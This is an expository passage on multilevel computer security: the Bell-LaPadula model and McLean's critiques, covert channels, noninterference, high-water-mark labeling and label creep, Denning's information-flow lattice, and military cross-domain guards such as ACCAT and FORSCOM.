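Checking the software of a multilevel computer required an exact statement of what the software had to prevent. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the best-known one at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, in a series of reports between 1973 and 1976. The first report, *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), defined a compromise as access to information by someone without a suitable clearance or without a need-to-know. Bell and LaPadula wanted to certify that no compromise could occur inside the computer, and they would not accept a probable answer.

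The Bell-LaPadula model describes a computer as a series of states. It gives a test for whether a state is secure and conditions under which a computer that starts in a secure state will stay in one.

### Dominance

The test compares security labels. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's compartments. For example, "Top Secret, NUCLEAR" dominates "Secret, NUCLEAR", which dominates plain "Secret". But neither "Top Secret" nor "Secret, NUCLEAR" dominates the other, because the first has the higher level and the second has a compartment the first lacks. This is why Colonel Cole, with a Top Secret clearance and no compartment approvals, could not read the Secret report on the nuclear weapons store.

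Dominance is transitive, so if label A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. If every copy of a piece of information goes into a file whose label dominates the source file's label, the information can therefore pass through any number of files without reaching anyone who lacks clearance for the original.

The labels also form a mathematical lattice. Any two labels have a lowest label that dominates both, with the higher of the two levels and all the compartments of either. If an analyst merges a "Secret, NUCLEAR" report with a "Top Secret, SIGNALS" report, the result should be labeled "Top Secret, NUCLEAR, SIGNALS". Any two labels also have a highest label that both dominate, with the lower of the two levels and only the compartments they share. In *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu (1993) treats Dorothy Denning's axioms about information flow as the theoretical foundation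 for such models.

According to *Multics Security Model* (Margulies and Tague, 1985), Multics supported eight levels and eighteen compartments. Since a label combines one level with any set of compartments, there are 8 × 2^18 = 2,097,152 possible labels. No installation would use more than a tiny fraction of them, but the computer can compare any two with the same rule.

### The state of the system

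The active parties in the model are subjects, which are running programs. Bell and LaPadula described them as surrogates for the users. The passive things that subjects use, such as files, are objects. In the final version of the model, a state has four parts:

- **Current accesses (b).** This is a list of which subjects have which objects open, and how. One entry might be "Adams's editor, fuel timetable, read".
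- **The permission matrix (M).** It has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the kinds of access that the subject may have to the object.
- **The level functions (f).** There are three of them. They give each subject's clearance, each object's label and each subject's current level.
- **The object hierarchy (H).** This is the tree of directories that contain the files.

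A subject's current level is the level at which it is working, and the subject's clearance must dominate that level. For example, a major with a Top Secret clearance works at Confidential while writing a Confidential memo.

The hierarchy reflects the design of Multics, the system Bell and LaPadula had in mind. An object's label has to dominate the label of the directory that contains it. Otherwise someone could be cleared for a file but unable to read the directory needed to find it.

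Margulies and Tague explain how Multics represented these abstractions. Each file had a list of the users who could open it and what they could do, which formed one column of the matrix. When a program first used a file, the software checked this list, compared the labels and recorded the permitted access in a descriptor. The hardware used the descriptor to check every later reference to the file. If someone changed the list, the software canceled the descriptors and worked out the access again. The descriptors were therefore part of the model's list of current accesses.

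### Three properties of a secure state

The model has four kinds of access, defined by whether a subject can observe an object's contents and whether the subject can alter them.

| Access | Observe? | Alter? | Condition under the *-property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Yes | No | The subject's current level dominates the object's label |
| Append | No | Yes | The object's label dominates the subject's current level |
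| Write | Yes | Yes | The two are equal |
| Execute | No | No | None |

"Execute" is an odd entry, because running a program on a real machine usually reveals something about its contents. Rushby (1986) reports in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* that Bell and LaPadula acknowledged this in a footnote. He also points out that they never formally defined observing and altering, so anyone who applies the model must decide whether, for example, seeing a file's name counts as observing the file.

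A state is secure if it has three properties. The simple security property is the ordinary rule for paper documents. A subject may have read or write access to an object only if the subject's clearance dominates the object's label. People often shorten this to "no read up".

The *-property, pronounced "star property", is the model's main addition to the rules for paper documents. It sets the conditions in the last column of the table, and its best-known consequence is "no write down". A program working at the Secret level may read Confidential files and append to Top Secret ones, but it may not alter a Confidential file.

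In the second volume of their reports, Bell and LaPadula stated the *-property without current levels. The label of every object a program could alter had to dominate the label of every object it could observe. For a program reading ten files and appending to five others, this rule required 10 × 5 = 50 comparisons. The third volume introduced the current level as a common reference point, so the system needed only one comparison per file, or 15 in all.

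The condition for appending allows a program to add material to a file that it cannot read, but many designers are stricter. Bellovin (2005) asks whether a Confidential process should be able to overwrite a Top Secret file, and says that systems usually require the labels to match exactly before a process can write. Such overwriting threatens the file's integrity, which Bell and LaPadula's properties do not protect. Kenneth Biba later inverted their rules to protect integrity.

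The discretionary security property requires every current access to appear in the permission matrix as well. Bell explains in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* that this property represents informal need-to-know. Compartments, which the 1973 report called "needs-to-know categories", are already part of the labels. The model therefore reproduces the paper system's division between mandatory and discretionary controls. But the computer can check only that someone has entered a permission, not whether the user still needs the file or ever did.

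### A Trojan horse in the editor

Suppose the air base has a multilevel computer. Captain Adams, who has a Secret clearance, is using a text editor to revise a Secret convoy plan. Evans, a programmer with no clearance, wrote the editor and hid extra code in it. Whenever someone opens a file, the editor also copies its contents into an Unclassified file called "scratch". Evans owns "scratch" and has given Adams permission to write to it.

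The editor runs with Adams's permissions and at Adams's current level, which is Secret. If the system checked only the permission matrix and the simple security property, the theft would succeed.

| Request | In the permission matrix? | Satisfies simple security? | Satisfies the *-property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams's editor opens the convoy plan to write | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adams's editor opens "scratch" to write | Yes | Yes | No |
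| Evans opens "scratch" to read | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The *-property stops the copy because write access requires equal labels, and the editor is working at Secret while "scratch" is Unclassified. A request for append access would also fail, since Unclassified does not dominate Secret. The matrix does not prevent the copy because Evans controls the relevant entry. Nor does the simple security property, because Adams is cleared to see anything Unclassified and Evans never opens the convoy plan. Each request looks harmless if the system ignores what else the editor has open.

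The editor could still copy the plan into another Secret file, but Evans could not read it there.

Adams, however, could leak the plan without a Trojan horse. She could memorize the route, start a new session at Unclassified and type it into "scratch", and the computer would allow it. The model leaves this possibility open because Bell and LaPadula trusted users like Adams, whom the agency has vetted and who can go to prison. They did not trust programs like the editor, which nobody has vetted and which the threat of prison cannot deter.

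This protection also inconveniences Adams when she is doing nothing wrong. If she is working on the plan and wants to email a caterer about lunch for 30 drivers, she has to start an Unclassified session, where she cannot open the plan to check the number of drivers. The system has to refuse innocent messages as well as leaks because it compares labels and does not examine what a message contains.

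### The Basic Security Theorem

A test for a single state is not enough, because a computer goes through an enormous number of states. Bell and LaPadula therefore proved what they called the Basic Security Theorem. In simplified form, it says that every state of a system is secure if and only if the first state is secure and every change of state meets two conditions:

- It adds no access that would violate one of the three properties in the new state.
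- It removes any existing access that would violate one of them in the new state.

The proof is by induction. The first state is secure by assumption. Each later state is secure if the one before it is, because any forbidden access in it would have to be either new or left over from the previous state. The first condition excludes new ones, and the second excludes leftovers. Every state the computer reaches is therefore secure.

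Designers can therefore check the rules for changing the state one at a time instead of considering every possible history. Bell and LaPadula did so for eleven rules based on Multics. When a program requests read access to a file, for instance, the rule checks that the program's clearance dominates the file's label and, unless the program is exempt from the *-property, that its current level does too. The model also checks discretionary permission. If the request passes, the rule adds one entry to the list of current accesses. A rule for giving up access needs no checks, since removing an entry cannot create a violation.

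In 1985 McLean showed in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* that the theorem is not evidence that the model is a good one, although some people had treated it that way. He replaced the *-property with a rule that is roughly its reverse, under which a program may write to a file only if the program's current level dominates the file's label. Programs could then copy secrets into unclassified files or, in his example, the *Washington Post*. The same theorem holds for this absurd model, with practically the same proof, because the induction works for any test that applies to one state at a time, whether or not the test is a good one.

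McLean acknowledged that Bell and LaPadula had not claimed otherwise. They wanted to show that maintaining security was simpler than avoiding deadlock, in which programs wait for each other forever. Bell later called the theorem's inductive character a pleasant feature of a property, not a justification for it.

### Trusted subjects

Some programs cannot do their jobs under the *-property. Suppose an intelligence officer reviews a Top Secret report, removes the sensitive passages and releases the rest at Secret. The program that produces the released version has to read a Top Secret file and write a Secret one, which is what the Trojan horse was designed to do with a different pair of levels. A program that restores lost files of every level from a backup tape has a similar problem.

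The model therefore includes "trusted subjects", which are exempt from the *-property but still have to satisfy the other two properties. According to Bell, the exemption came from difficulties with an early MITRE prototype of a secure Unix system, where the original *-property proved too simple. The simple security property matters separately only for trusted subjects. An ordinary program cannot read above its current level, and its clearance dominates that level, so it could not violate simple security without also violating the *-property.

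Under this exemption, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about where a program designated as trusted puts the information it reads. Somebody has to examine the program's code and decide that it will release only what it should.

That examination is harder than it sounds. Rushby describes a flaw that a researcher named Taylor found. A trusted program is copying one Confidential file into another, which is harmless. Before it finishes, a second program raises the source file's label to Secret and writes Secret material into it. The trusted program keeps copying, so the Secret material ends up in a Confidential file. The programmer made no error in the copying itself but failed to consider that the label might change partway through. The system can prevent this by blocking changes to a file's label while any program has the file open.

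### System Z

McLean made a more serious criticism of the model itself. In June 1986 he described an imaginary computer called System Z to an electronic discussion group, and he published the argument the next year. *Reasoning About Security Models* defines System Z as a system that starts in a secure state and has only one operation. Whenever a subject asks for any kind of access to an object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest possible level, enters the permission in the matrix and grants the request.

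Suppose Evans asks System Z for the Top Secret air defense plan. The system relabels the plan and everything else Unclassified, adds Evans's permission to the matrix and opens the file. The new state passes all three tests, because Unclassified dominates Unclassified and the matrix contains the permission. Every later state will pass too. System Z is therefore secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition, although it gives anyone any file on request.

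McLean concluded that an adequate definition of security had to restrict both individual states and how the system moved from one state to the next. He proposed, roughly, that a single action should not both change labels and grant access. System Z does both, so it fails this test. But McLean admitted that he was not satisfied with his own version either, because it let the system lower an object's label whenever nobody had the object open. A slower System Z could lower the plan's label in one step and, once the owner had entered a permission, open the plan for Evans in another.

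Rushby had noticed the same gap in one of the eleven Multics rules. The rule for changing an object's label prohibits untrusted subjects from lowering it. Rushby called this condition "utterly essential" to real security, but the formal definition of a secure state doesn't require it.

#### Bell's reply

Bell answered in 1988 that McLean had misunderstood what the model was for. It was an abstraction, he said, like Newton's account of the planets, and was meant to capture a few important aspects of security, not to define it completely. A designer who applied the model to a real system and found a rule like System Z's could remove the rule if nobody wanted it.

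Bell also argued that someone might want a rule that lowers every label at once. Forward observers, for example, might carry a portable computer near enemy lines. If the enemy is about to capture them, the computer should overwrite every file and then relabel the empty files Unclassified. The model records who has access to a file but not what is in it, so it shows the relabeling but not the overwriting. Bell said that many systems approved for system-high operation had such a function.

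This example shows that a rule that lowers every label isn't always a mistake, but it also supports part of McLean's case. Relabeling a blank file is safe, unlike relabeling the air defense plan, yet the model treats both the same because its rules don't depend on a file's contents. Bell was right that McLean had judged the model as a complete definition of security, which Bell and LaPadula had not offered, but other people had treated it as close to one. McLean quoted a statement in the Defense Department's 1983 evaluation criteria that the *-property was "sufficient to prevent the compromise of information by Trojan Horse attacks". System Z satisfies the *-property and would let any Trojan horse read anything.

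#### Tranquility

The obvious remedy is to stop labels from changing, a condition Bell called tranquility and defined in two versions. Strong tranquility, under which an object's label never changes after the initial state, rules out System Z. Weak tranquility lets a label change only when a subject with the authority to change it explicitly asks, which also rules out System Z unless the designers have given every user the authority to relabel everything.

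Bell and McLean disagreed about whether tranquility had always been part of the model. Bell pointed out that the first report included it. McLean had already noted that the 1976 report, generally treated as the definitive version, did not mention tranquility and contained a rule for changing labels that violated it. He thought this was understandable, since a system that never allowed labels to change would be too restrictive to use. Officials could not, for example, declassify information that no longer needed to be secret.

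Multics was close to weak tranquility in practice. Margulies and Tague report that nobody could change an object's label except by special privilege or by returning the object to the system, which for a file meant deleting it. The system also labeled each process when it created it, which helped with another difficulty that McLean raised. If a program can lower its own current level, it can write what it remembers from higher-level reading at the lower level. A new process started at the lower level doesn't have that memory.

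### Confinement and covert channels

Even if labels never change and no program is exempt, a Trojan horse may be able to leak information by other means. Butler Lampson described this in 1973 as the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on someone's data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. He distinguished three kinds of channel a program might use.

A storage channel is something the program can change and an outsider can inspect, such as a file or the lock that shows whether a file is in use. A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce, such as a customer's bill, in which a service could hide data. A covert channel is a path not intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer. Later writers also call many storage channels covert, including locks.

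Suppose the *-property prevents Adams's editor from writing to "scratch". Evans could change the editor so that it keeps the processor busy for one second to send a 1 and does nothing for one second to send a 0. Meanwhile, an Unclassified program that Evans is running times a simple calculation. If the calculation is slow, the bit was a 1. The two programs never open the same file, so the list of current accesses contains nothing forbidden. Other users also affect the computer's speed, so the message will contain errors, but the programs can reduce them by repeating each bit several times.

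Some channels of this kind arise from the model's own rules. Rushby describes one that Tasker, of MITRE, discovered. A Trojan horse working at Secret reads a Secret file, then opens some Unclassified files, chosen so that the pattern of open and closed files encodes part of the secret. It closes the Secret file, lowers its current level to Unclassified and checks which files it has open. It can then write the pattern into an Unclassified file, even though every state along the way is secure by the model's definition. With eight files, one round carries eight bits, so a 256-bit encryption key would take 32 rounds.

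Covert channels are often slow, but the most valuable secrets can be short. The table below gives the time to leak a 256-bit key and a one-megabyte file (eight million bits), assuming no errors.

| Rate | 256-bit key | One-megabyte file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | About 93 days |
| 100 bits per second | 2.56 seconds | About 22 hours |

A limit of one bit per second would therefore protect a large collection of documents fairly well, but it would barely delay the theft of a key. If Evans has already recorded the encrypted messages that the key protects, the key may be worth more than any single file.

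Designers can slow these channels down but often cannot remove them without hurting performance. They could stop the processor channel by giving each level a fixed share of the processor's time, whether or not anyone at that level was using it. The computer would then waste any time that a level didn't need, which loses much of the advantage of sharing a machine. They could also add random delays, which make the signal harder to read but slow down honest users.

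### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition that covers many such channels without listing them. They said that one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This definition is based on what users type and see, whereas Bell and LaPadula's model restricts which subjects inside the computer can open which objects.

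Applied to labels, the test works as follows. Take any sequence of commands from all the users, and record what the computer shows an Unclassified user at the end. Now delete every command that came from a user at a higher level, start the computer again and run the commands that remain. The Unclassified user must see the same thing. If purge(α) is the sequence α without the higher users' commands, then for every possible sequence α:

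output(α) = output(purge(α))

Here "output" means what the computer shows the Unclassified user in response to their next command. A system satisfies noninterference if the same condition holds for users at every label. For each user, the purge deletes the commands of everyone whose label is not dominated by that user's label.

Suppose all users of a computer share a single disk. A Secret user fills the disk, and an Unclassified user who then tries to create a file gets the message "disk full". If we delete the Secret user's commands and run the sequence again, the Unclassified user can create the file. The outputs differ, so the system fails the test. A Trojan horse could use this difference to send one bit at a time by filling and emptying the disk, even though neither user has opened a file they should not.

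System Z also fails the test. Evans sees the air defense plan only because someone at Top Secret typed it in, so deleting that person's commands would change what Evans sees. System Z cannot pass by changing the plan's labels afterward, because the result doesn't depend on them.

The definition of noninterference covers only the outputs that the designer includes in the mathematical description of the system. If the description omits response times, it can satisfy the definition while the real system still leaks information through them.

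The basic definition is also too strict for many real tasks. When an intelligence officer releases a Secret summary of a Top Secret report, people at Secret see something that depends on what people at Top Secret did, so the release counts as interference. An encrypted message sent over an unclassified network also counts, because the encrypted text depends on the secret text even if nobody without the key can read it. Designers who want to permit either must specify exceptions, and someone must judge whether each one is safe, as with trusted subjects.

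## High-water marks and label creep

The *-property fixes each file's label in advance and forbids any write that would carry information to a lower level. An older rule allows the write but raises the label of the result. ADEPT-50, the time-sharing system that Weissman described in 1969, used this older rule. It ran at several sites in the Pentagon, according to Landwehr.

### How ADEPT-50 labeled files

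ADEPT gave a security profile to every user, terminal, job and file. A job was a user's session, which could include up to four programs at once. Each profile had an authority (one of four levels from Unclassified to Top Secret), a category set (up to 16 compartments) and a franchise (a list of users, which represented need-to-know).

The job's limits depended on both the user and the terminal:

A_job = min(A_user, A_terminal)

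C_job = C_user ∩ C_terminal

A user with a Top Secret clearance who logged in at a Secret terminal therefore got a Secret job, with only the compartments the user and the terminal shared. The job could open a file if its authority and categories dominated the file's and the user was on the file's franchise list.

ADEPT also kept a history of the files each job had opened. The history started at the lowest level with no compartments. When the job opened file f as its e-th file, ADEPT updated the history:

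A_h(e) = max(A_h(e−1), A_f)

C_h(e) = C_h(e−1) ∪ C_f

Weissman called the result the security "high-water mark", after the ring that water leaves on a bathtub. If the job created a file, ADEPT labeled the file with the current high-water mark. It applied the rule again when the program closed the file, so nobody could keep a label low by creating the file first and opening more highly classified files afterward.

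Suppose Major Brooks, who has a Top Secret clearance and approval for NUCLEAR, also gets approval for a compartment called CRYPTO. Brooks logs in at a Secret terminal that has both compartments.

| Brooks's job opens | Label of the file | High-water mark afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Canteen hours | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Weapons store inspection | Secret, NUCLEAR | Secret, NUCLEAR |
| Cipher machine repairs | Confidential, CRYPTO | Secret, NUCLEAR, CRYPTO |

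Brooks then creates a file containing only the line "The canteen closes at six." ADEPT marks it Secret, NUCLEAR, CRYPTO, which is more restrictive than the label of any file Brooks opened. Colonel Cole, who commands the base but has no compartment approvals, cannot read it.

The rule required little computation, only a comparison of levels and a union of two short lists. Weissman estimated that all of ADEPT's security controls together used 1 or 2 percent of processor time. He also described a dispute about automatic labeling, in which operations staff feared too many overclassified files and security officers feared too many underclassified ones. He mostly sided with the security officers, reasoning that most new files came from existing ones, so it made sense to combine the labels of everything the job had opened. He admitted that this tended to overclassify files created late in a job.

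### Restrictions that did not follow the data

ADEPT kept no history for the franchise, because Weissman saw no need for one. The user who created a file owned it and decided who else could read it. If Brooks copied a report that its owner had limited to three people, the copy kept the report's level and compartments but lost its list of readers. Brooks could then share the copy with anyone who had the right clearance and approvals.

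An alternative is to give the new file only the readers on every source's list. If one source lists Brooks and Adams and another lists Brooks and Cole, only Brooks could read the new file. Landwehr reports that Hinke and Schaefer considered this for a secure database on Multics but recommended against it, because the list would tend to shrink to the person writing the file.

ADEPT had a more serious gap than overprotecting harmless files. It raised the labels of new files but not existing ones. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, pointed out that a job with a Top Secret clearance could apparently copy a Top Secret file into an existing Unclassified one. A Trojan horse could do the same without the user's knowledge.

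### Why labels creep upward

A job's high-water mark is computed from maximums and unions, which never shrink as inputs are added, so the mark can only stay the same or rise until it reaches the job's limits. The files the job creates then raise the marks of other jobs that open them. This upward drift of labels, until most outputs are marked more sensitive than their content warrants, is called label creep.

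Label creep can happen quickly. Suppose 5 percent of an office's documents are in the NUCLEAR compartment, everyone there has approval for it, and people write each new document after opening two random documents from the previous batch. The share of documents without the NUCLEAR label falls from 95 percent to 0.95², or about 90 percent, in the next batch, and to 0.95³², or about 19 percent, after five batches. More than 80 percent of the new documents would then be marked NUCLEAR, even if none of them discussed nuclear weapons. People don't choose what to read at random, so creep would probably be slower in real offices, but nothing in the high-water-mark rule would reverse it.

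ADEPT let users limit label creep in advance. Someone who expected to do only ordinary work could lower the job's clearance as far as its current high-water mark. The job then could not open anything that would raise the mark.

### Denning's lattice

Denning extended the idea from files to the variables inside a program. In her model, each object has a security class, and an operator written ⊕ combines two classes into the lowest class that dominates both. An arrow means that information may flow from one class to another. If a program calculates b from a₁ to aₙ, the model requires:

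class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b)

A system can satisfy this condition by refusing the operation when b's class is too low, as in the Bell-LaPadula model, or by raising b's class, as ADEPT did with new files.

Applying the rule to variables makes it more precise. If a program opens all three of Brooks's files but copies only the canteen hours into its output, the output can remain Unclassified because the contents of the other files did not affect it.

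But information can also reach a variable without the program copying it there. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b starts at some other value. Anyone who looks at b afterward can tell whether a was zero. She called this an implicit flow. It happens even when a is not zero and the program assigns nothing to b.

Implicit flows can defeat a system that raises labels only when a program assigns a value. Denning took the following example from J. S. Fenton. Suppose a is a Secret variable that is either true or false, and b and c are Unclassified and start as false. The program has two steps:

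1. If a is false, set c to true.
2. If c is false, set b to true.

| Value of a | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True | c is false and Unclassified | b is true and Unclassified |
| False | c is true and Secret | b is false and Unclassified |

Either way, b ends up with a's value but an Unclassified label. Denning's solution was for the compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, to add an instruction after step 1 that raises c's label whether or not the program has changed c.

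The solution stops the leak but makes label creep worse, because a variable can now become Secret even when the program doesn't write to it. The rule also applies regardless of what the branches do. If a program sets b to 1 in both branches of a test on a, b contains no information about a but still gets a's label.

Raising a label can itself reveal information. Denning noted that if a file's class rises above a user's clearance, the user can see that the file has disappeared. A program could use the disappearance as a prearranged signal to an outsider, meaning "0".

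A compiler can avoid some of these problems by checking the whole program before it runs. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* presents a check simple enough for most existing compilers. It does not slow the program down, and a program cannot signal secrets by deliberately causing violations that appear in an error log. But it requires programmers to declare a security class for every object the program uses, and they may not know the classes in advance. Zheng and Myers, in *Dynamic Security Labels and Static Information Flow Control*, observed that real systems have policies that nobody can determine when analyzing the program. They designed a language that lets labels vary at run time but still checks the flows before the program runs.

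### Ways to bring labels down

#### Fresh processes

The simplest remedy is for Brooks to log out and back in. The new job's high-water mark is Unclassified, so a note about the canteen gets the right label. But Brooks has to keep sensitive and ordinary work in separate sessions, and open any file needed for both once in each session.

A fresh process is also safe only if the old one left nothing behind for it. Denning showed this by splitting Fenton's program between two processes. The first runs step 1 and ends, and the second runs step 2 with a clean history. The secret still ends up in b with an Unclassified label, even though neither process's label ever falls. To prevent this, the system must relabel or erase anything the first process could have used to leave a signal.

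#### Finer labels

In a lecture on enforcement, Chong distinguishes coarse-grained systems, which track information by containers such as processes, from fine-grained ones, which track individual values or variables. Paper documents allow a similar choice. Landwehr describes a document as a series of paragraphs, each with its own classification, and the document usually takes the highest one. A computer could keep the paragraphs separate and show each reader only those they are permitted to see.

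Finer labels reduce creep, but there are more of them to assign and check, and implicit flows become harder to ignore. They help only if the system can determine which inputs affected an output, which is difficult when a person or an AI agent wrote it.

#### Relabeling with the user's approval

Another possibility is to ask the user. *Design of a Message Processing System for a Multilevel Secure Environment* (Ames and Oestreicher, 1978) described SIGMA, a message system for a military command. Its users changed levels constantly, since someone might read a Secret message and want to send an Unclassified reply. The designers thought it clearly unacceptable to make people work at one level at a time.

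SIGMA ran a separate process for each level a user could work at, and its terminal divided the screen into windows, each with its own level. If a user wanted to lower the classification of some text, a trusted process cleared the screen and displayed the text 19 lines at a time. Once the user had confirmed all of it, the trusted process logged the change and passed the text to a process at the new level.

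This lets someone who understands the content decide, but it takes time and attention. A 190-line report fills ten screens, and a user who has approved many harmless texts may stop reading carefully. Landwehr noted that a malicious program can hide information in details such as line spacing, so even careful reading may not be enough.

Ames and Oestreicher also found that strict enforcement sometimes added little security. If a user searched a Secret file and found an Unclassified message to edit, the Secret process could not pass the message's identifying number to the Unclassified process. The user had to read the number and type it in, which carried the same information downward. SIGMA therefore transferred the number for the user, but only in a fixed format and only after the user pressed a special key.

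SIGMA's computer had no security kernel, so the experiment could show how people worked under these rules but not whether the software would withstand an attack. According to Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean, experience with the experiment and with prototype secure systems led the Naval Research Laboratory to define security in terms of the application rather than the operating system. This makes sense for messages, because an operating system handles files, while a message program can distinguish a draft from a released order.

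#### Controlled downgrading

An organization can instead reserve downgrading for particular officials or for trusted subjects, which are programs exempt from the *-property. A guard between two systems can also review material before releasing it. Fewer people can then make a harmful mistake, but everyone else has to wait for them to downgrade or release material.

A cautious labeling rule can make leaks easier to hide, because label creep makes reviewers less reliable at judging downgrading requests. Landwehr warned that routine overclassification would probably lead to routine downgrading, which would make errors and deliberate violations harder to detect. Suppose reviewers approve 1,000 requests a month, five of them improper. If better labeling eliminated 900 of the legitimate requests, an auditor would have to check only 100 approvals to find those five.

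Labels can also expire. A 1970 Defense Science Board task force on secrecy, quoted by FAS, thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for even five years and that one year was a more reasonable assumption. Automatic expiry needs no reviewer, but a fixed date applies regardless of what a document contains. Defenders of a later executive order that dropped 6- and 20-year limits complained that such limits had "substituted for judgment".

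### How people classify documents

Derivative classification, in which authors carry forward the markings of their sources, resembles a high-water mark, but the marking depends only on what the author uses, not on everything the author has read. Brooks can read the inspection report in the morning and write a note about the canteen in the afternoon without marking it Secret. Paragraph markings also help, because an author who takes only an Unclassified paragraph from a Secret report need not copy the report's overall level. This advantage is lost if the original author has marked the entire text Secret.

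Still, one poor decision can spread widely, since the 2017 figures given earlier amount to about 840 derivative decisions for every original one. Authors also have a reason to choose higher labels, because a leak caused by a label that is too low can end a career, while hardly anyone notices a label that is too high.

Human judgment is most useful for aggregation, where harmless items become sensitive in combination. Label creep overclassifies information, but high-water marks underclassify these combinations because joining two Unclassified items always gives an Unclassified result. This would happen if a program joined the earlier photograph of the Statue of Liberty to its caption about a secret weapon. Designers can deal with combinations they foresee by giving the items different categories. For example, Denning suggested controlling names, salaries and name-salary pairs separately. However,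 this doesn't help with combinations nobody foresees, and each new category gives labels another way to creep.

#### Estimates of overclassification

The CIA (2013) released an internal study that found overclassification and unnecessary classification throughout the history of the classification system, including its nineteenth-century precursors. The finding is a historical judgment rather than a measured rate.

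The best-known estimate of overclassification in these sources comes from Arthur Goldberg, a former ambassador to the United Nations, who testified to a House subcommittee after the leak of the Pentagon Papers. According to Time's *The U.S. Mania for Classification*, he said that 75 percent of the documents he had read and written should never have been classified, and that another 15 percent should have been secret only for a short time. He based this on his own experience, not a random sample. Diplomatic papers that reached a senior official may differ a good deal from weapons designs, for example, so the estimate is weak evidence about the government as a whole.

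Declassification reviews cover far more documents. President Clinton's 1995 order created a process for quickly opening huge numbers of records dating back to World War II, and David (2007) found in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* that reviewers were declassifying a fairly large percentage of what they examined. But a high release rate does not show that the original labels were wrong, because a convoy route may deserve a Secret label on the day the convoy leaves and none fifty years later. To measure overclassification, reviewers would have to take a random sample of new documents and judge each by what its author knew at the time.

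## Guards and cross-domain systems

Separate networks protect classified data best when nothing passes between them, but much military work requires data to cross. Headquarters staff develop a deployment plan at a high classification and send parts of it as orders to units on lower networks. In what Cryptosmith calls "sensor to shooter" systems, highly classified intelligence becomes a command for combat units whose radios handle nothing above Secret. Data also has to move up, since a Top Secret planner may need software updates, newspaper reports and supply records from lower networks.

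A guard is a trusted device or program that inspects what passes between systems at different security levels. Officials now call guards and similar equipment cross-domain solutions. A guard that releases information downward breaks the *-property, so it must contain a trusted subject. According to Cryptosmith, such exceptions eroded the military's interest in multilevel computers because they showed that practical systems didn't rely entirely on the controls that had cost so much to build.

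In *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997) noted that developers had built only a handful of high-assurance multilevel computers in 20 years, and that military users rarely put them into operation. They therefore wanted people to do their general work on commercial computers and to use special-purpose trusted devices only for keeping the security levels apart.

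### An order passes through a guard

Suppose planners at the air base work on a Top Secret network and the convoy dispatchers work on a Secret one. A planning program sends a convoy order with four fields: one of eight routes, a departure time to the nearest quarter hour, a number of trucks from 1 to 30, and remarks of up to 500 characters. The guard handles the order in six steps:

1. **Format.** It checks that all the fields are there and that each holds a permitted value. An order for 31 trucks fails.
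2. **Label.** It checks that the order is marked Secret or lower and that this sender may send orders to this destination.
3. **Content.** It searches the remarks for forbidden terms, such as the names of compartments.
4. **Review.** If the remarks contain anything except standard phrases, it shows the order to a human reviewer.
5. **Release.** If the reviewer approves, it writes a new copy of the order on the Secret network.
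6. **Log.** It records the order, the sender and the reviewer's decision.

The label check mainly catches mistakes. A Trojan horse in the planning program could mark a Top Secret text "Secret", and the text would still pass the label check. The other checks therefore have to work even if the label is false.

### The ACCAT and FORSCOM guards

Logicon's *FORSCOM Security Monitor (FSM) Computer Program Development Specification* (1981) describes two guards from around 1980 that differed mainly in how much work they left to people. The ACCAT Guard connected computers at a higher and a lower security level over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Users on either side could send mail to the other side or query a database there, and they could write their queries in the database's own language or in English. Staff translated the English queries by hand.

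Before data could pass from high to low, a "security watch officer" had to view all of it, accept the release and then confirm the decision, according to slides in the Department of Defense's *Proceedings of the Fourth Seminar on the DoD Computer Security Initiative* (1981). The guard logged every release.

Tests of the ACCAT Guard led its developers to look for ways to reduce the officer's workload. They tried one in the FORSCOM Security Monitor, a guard for the Army's Forces Command. The command had a Top Secret computer system and wanted people at less secure sites to use it from their terminals. Without a guard, it would have had to upgrade every site to Top Secret.

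A user at one of these sites logged on to the guard, which then logged the user on to the Top Secret system. The guard checked each command the user typed. If a command was malformed or reserved for privileged users, the guard reported an error and did not forward it.

The guard automatically released a reply from the system if it recognized the reply exactly in the context of what the user was doing. Most of these replies were standard prompts. Anything else, such as a message from another person, went to a human "screener", who read it one screen at a time, decided whether to release it and confirmed the decision. The guard assigned screeners to users partly by how busy each screener was.

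Automatic release could reduce the number of screeners a guard needs. In a hypothetical system where 30 users each receive one reply a minute and a screener takes 20 seconds to read each reply, the guard needs ten screeners working without a break. If 80 percent of the replies are standard prompts that can be released automatically, it needs two.

For automatic release, the slides also require that the replies not exceed a certain "bandwidth". This limit makes sense because even harmless prompts can carry a message. If a Trojan horse on the Top Secret computer can choose among 16 prompts, each choice conveys four bits, and 64 prompts can spell out a 256-bit encryption key.

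Logicon planned to try the guard in a military exercise called PROUD SPIRIT, on an ordinary version of Unix and with no real threat present. The exercise would therefore be a better test of workload than of security. The CIA's *RECON/GUARD Confidence Tests* called for simulating an attacker with a specially written "trap-door" program in many of the acceptance tests for another guard.

By August 1981 Logicon had installed hardware for both guards and could demonstrate the software. For the ACCAT Guard, it planned to automate sanitization, the removal of sensitive details, and then verify the automatic sanitizer so thoroughly that the guard would no longer need a watch officer.

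### Fixed formats, free text and pictures

A fixed format limits how much a Trojan horse can hide. Without the remarks, the convoy order has 8 × 96 × 30 = 23,040 possible versions, so it can carry at most log₂ 23,040, or about 14.5 bits. The Trojan horse would need at least 18 orders to leak a 256-bit key, and people would probably notice trucks being sent to odd places at odd times.

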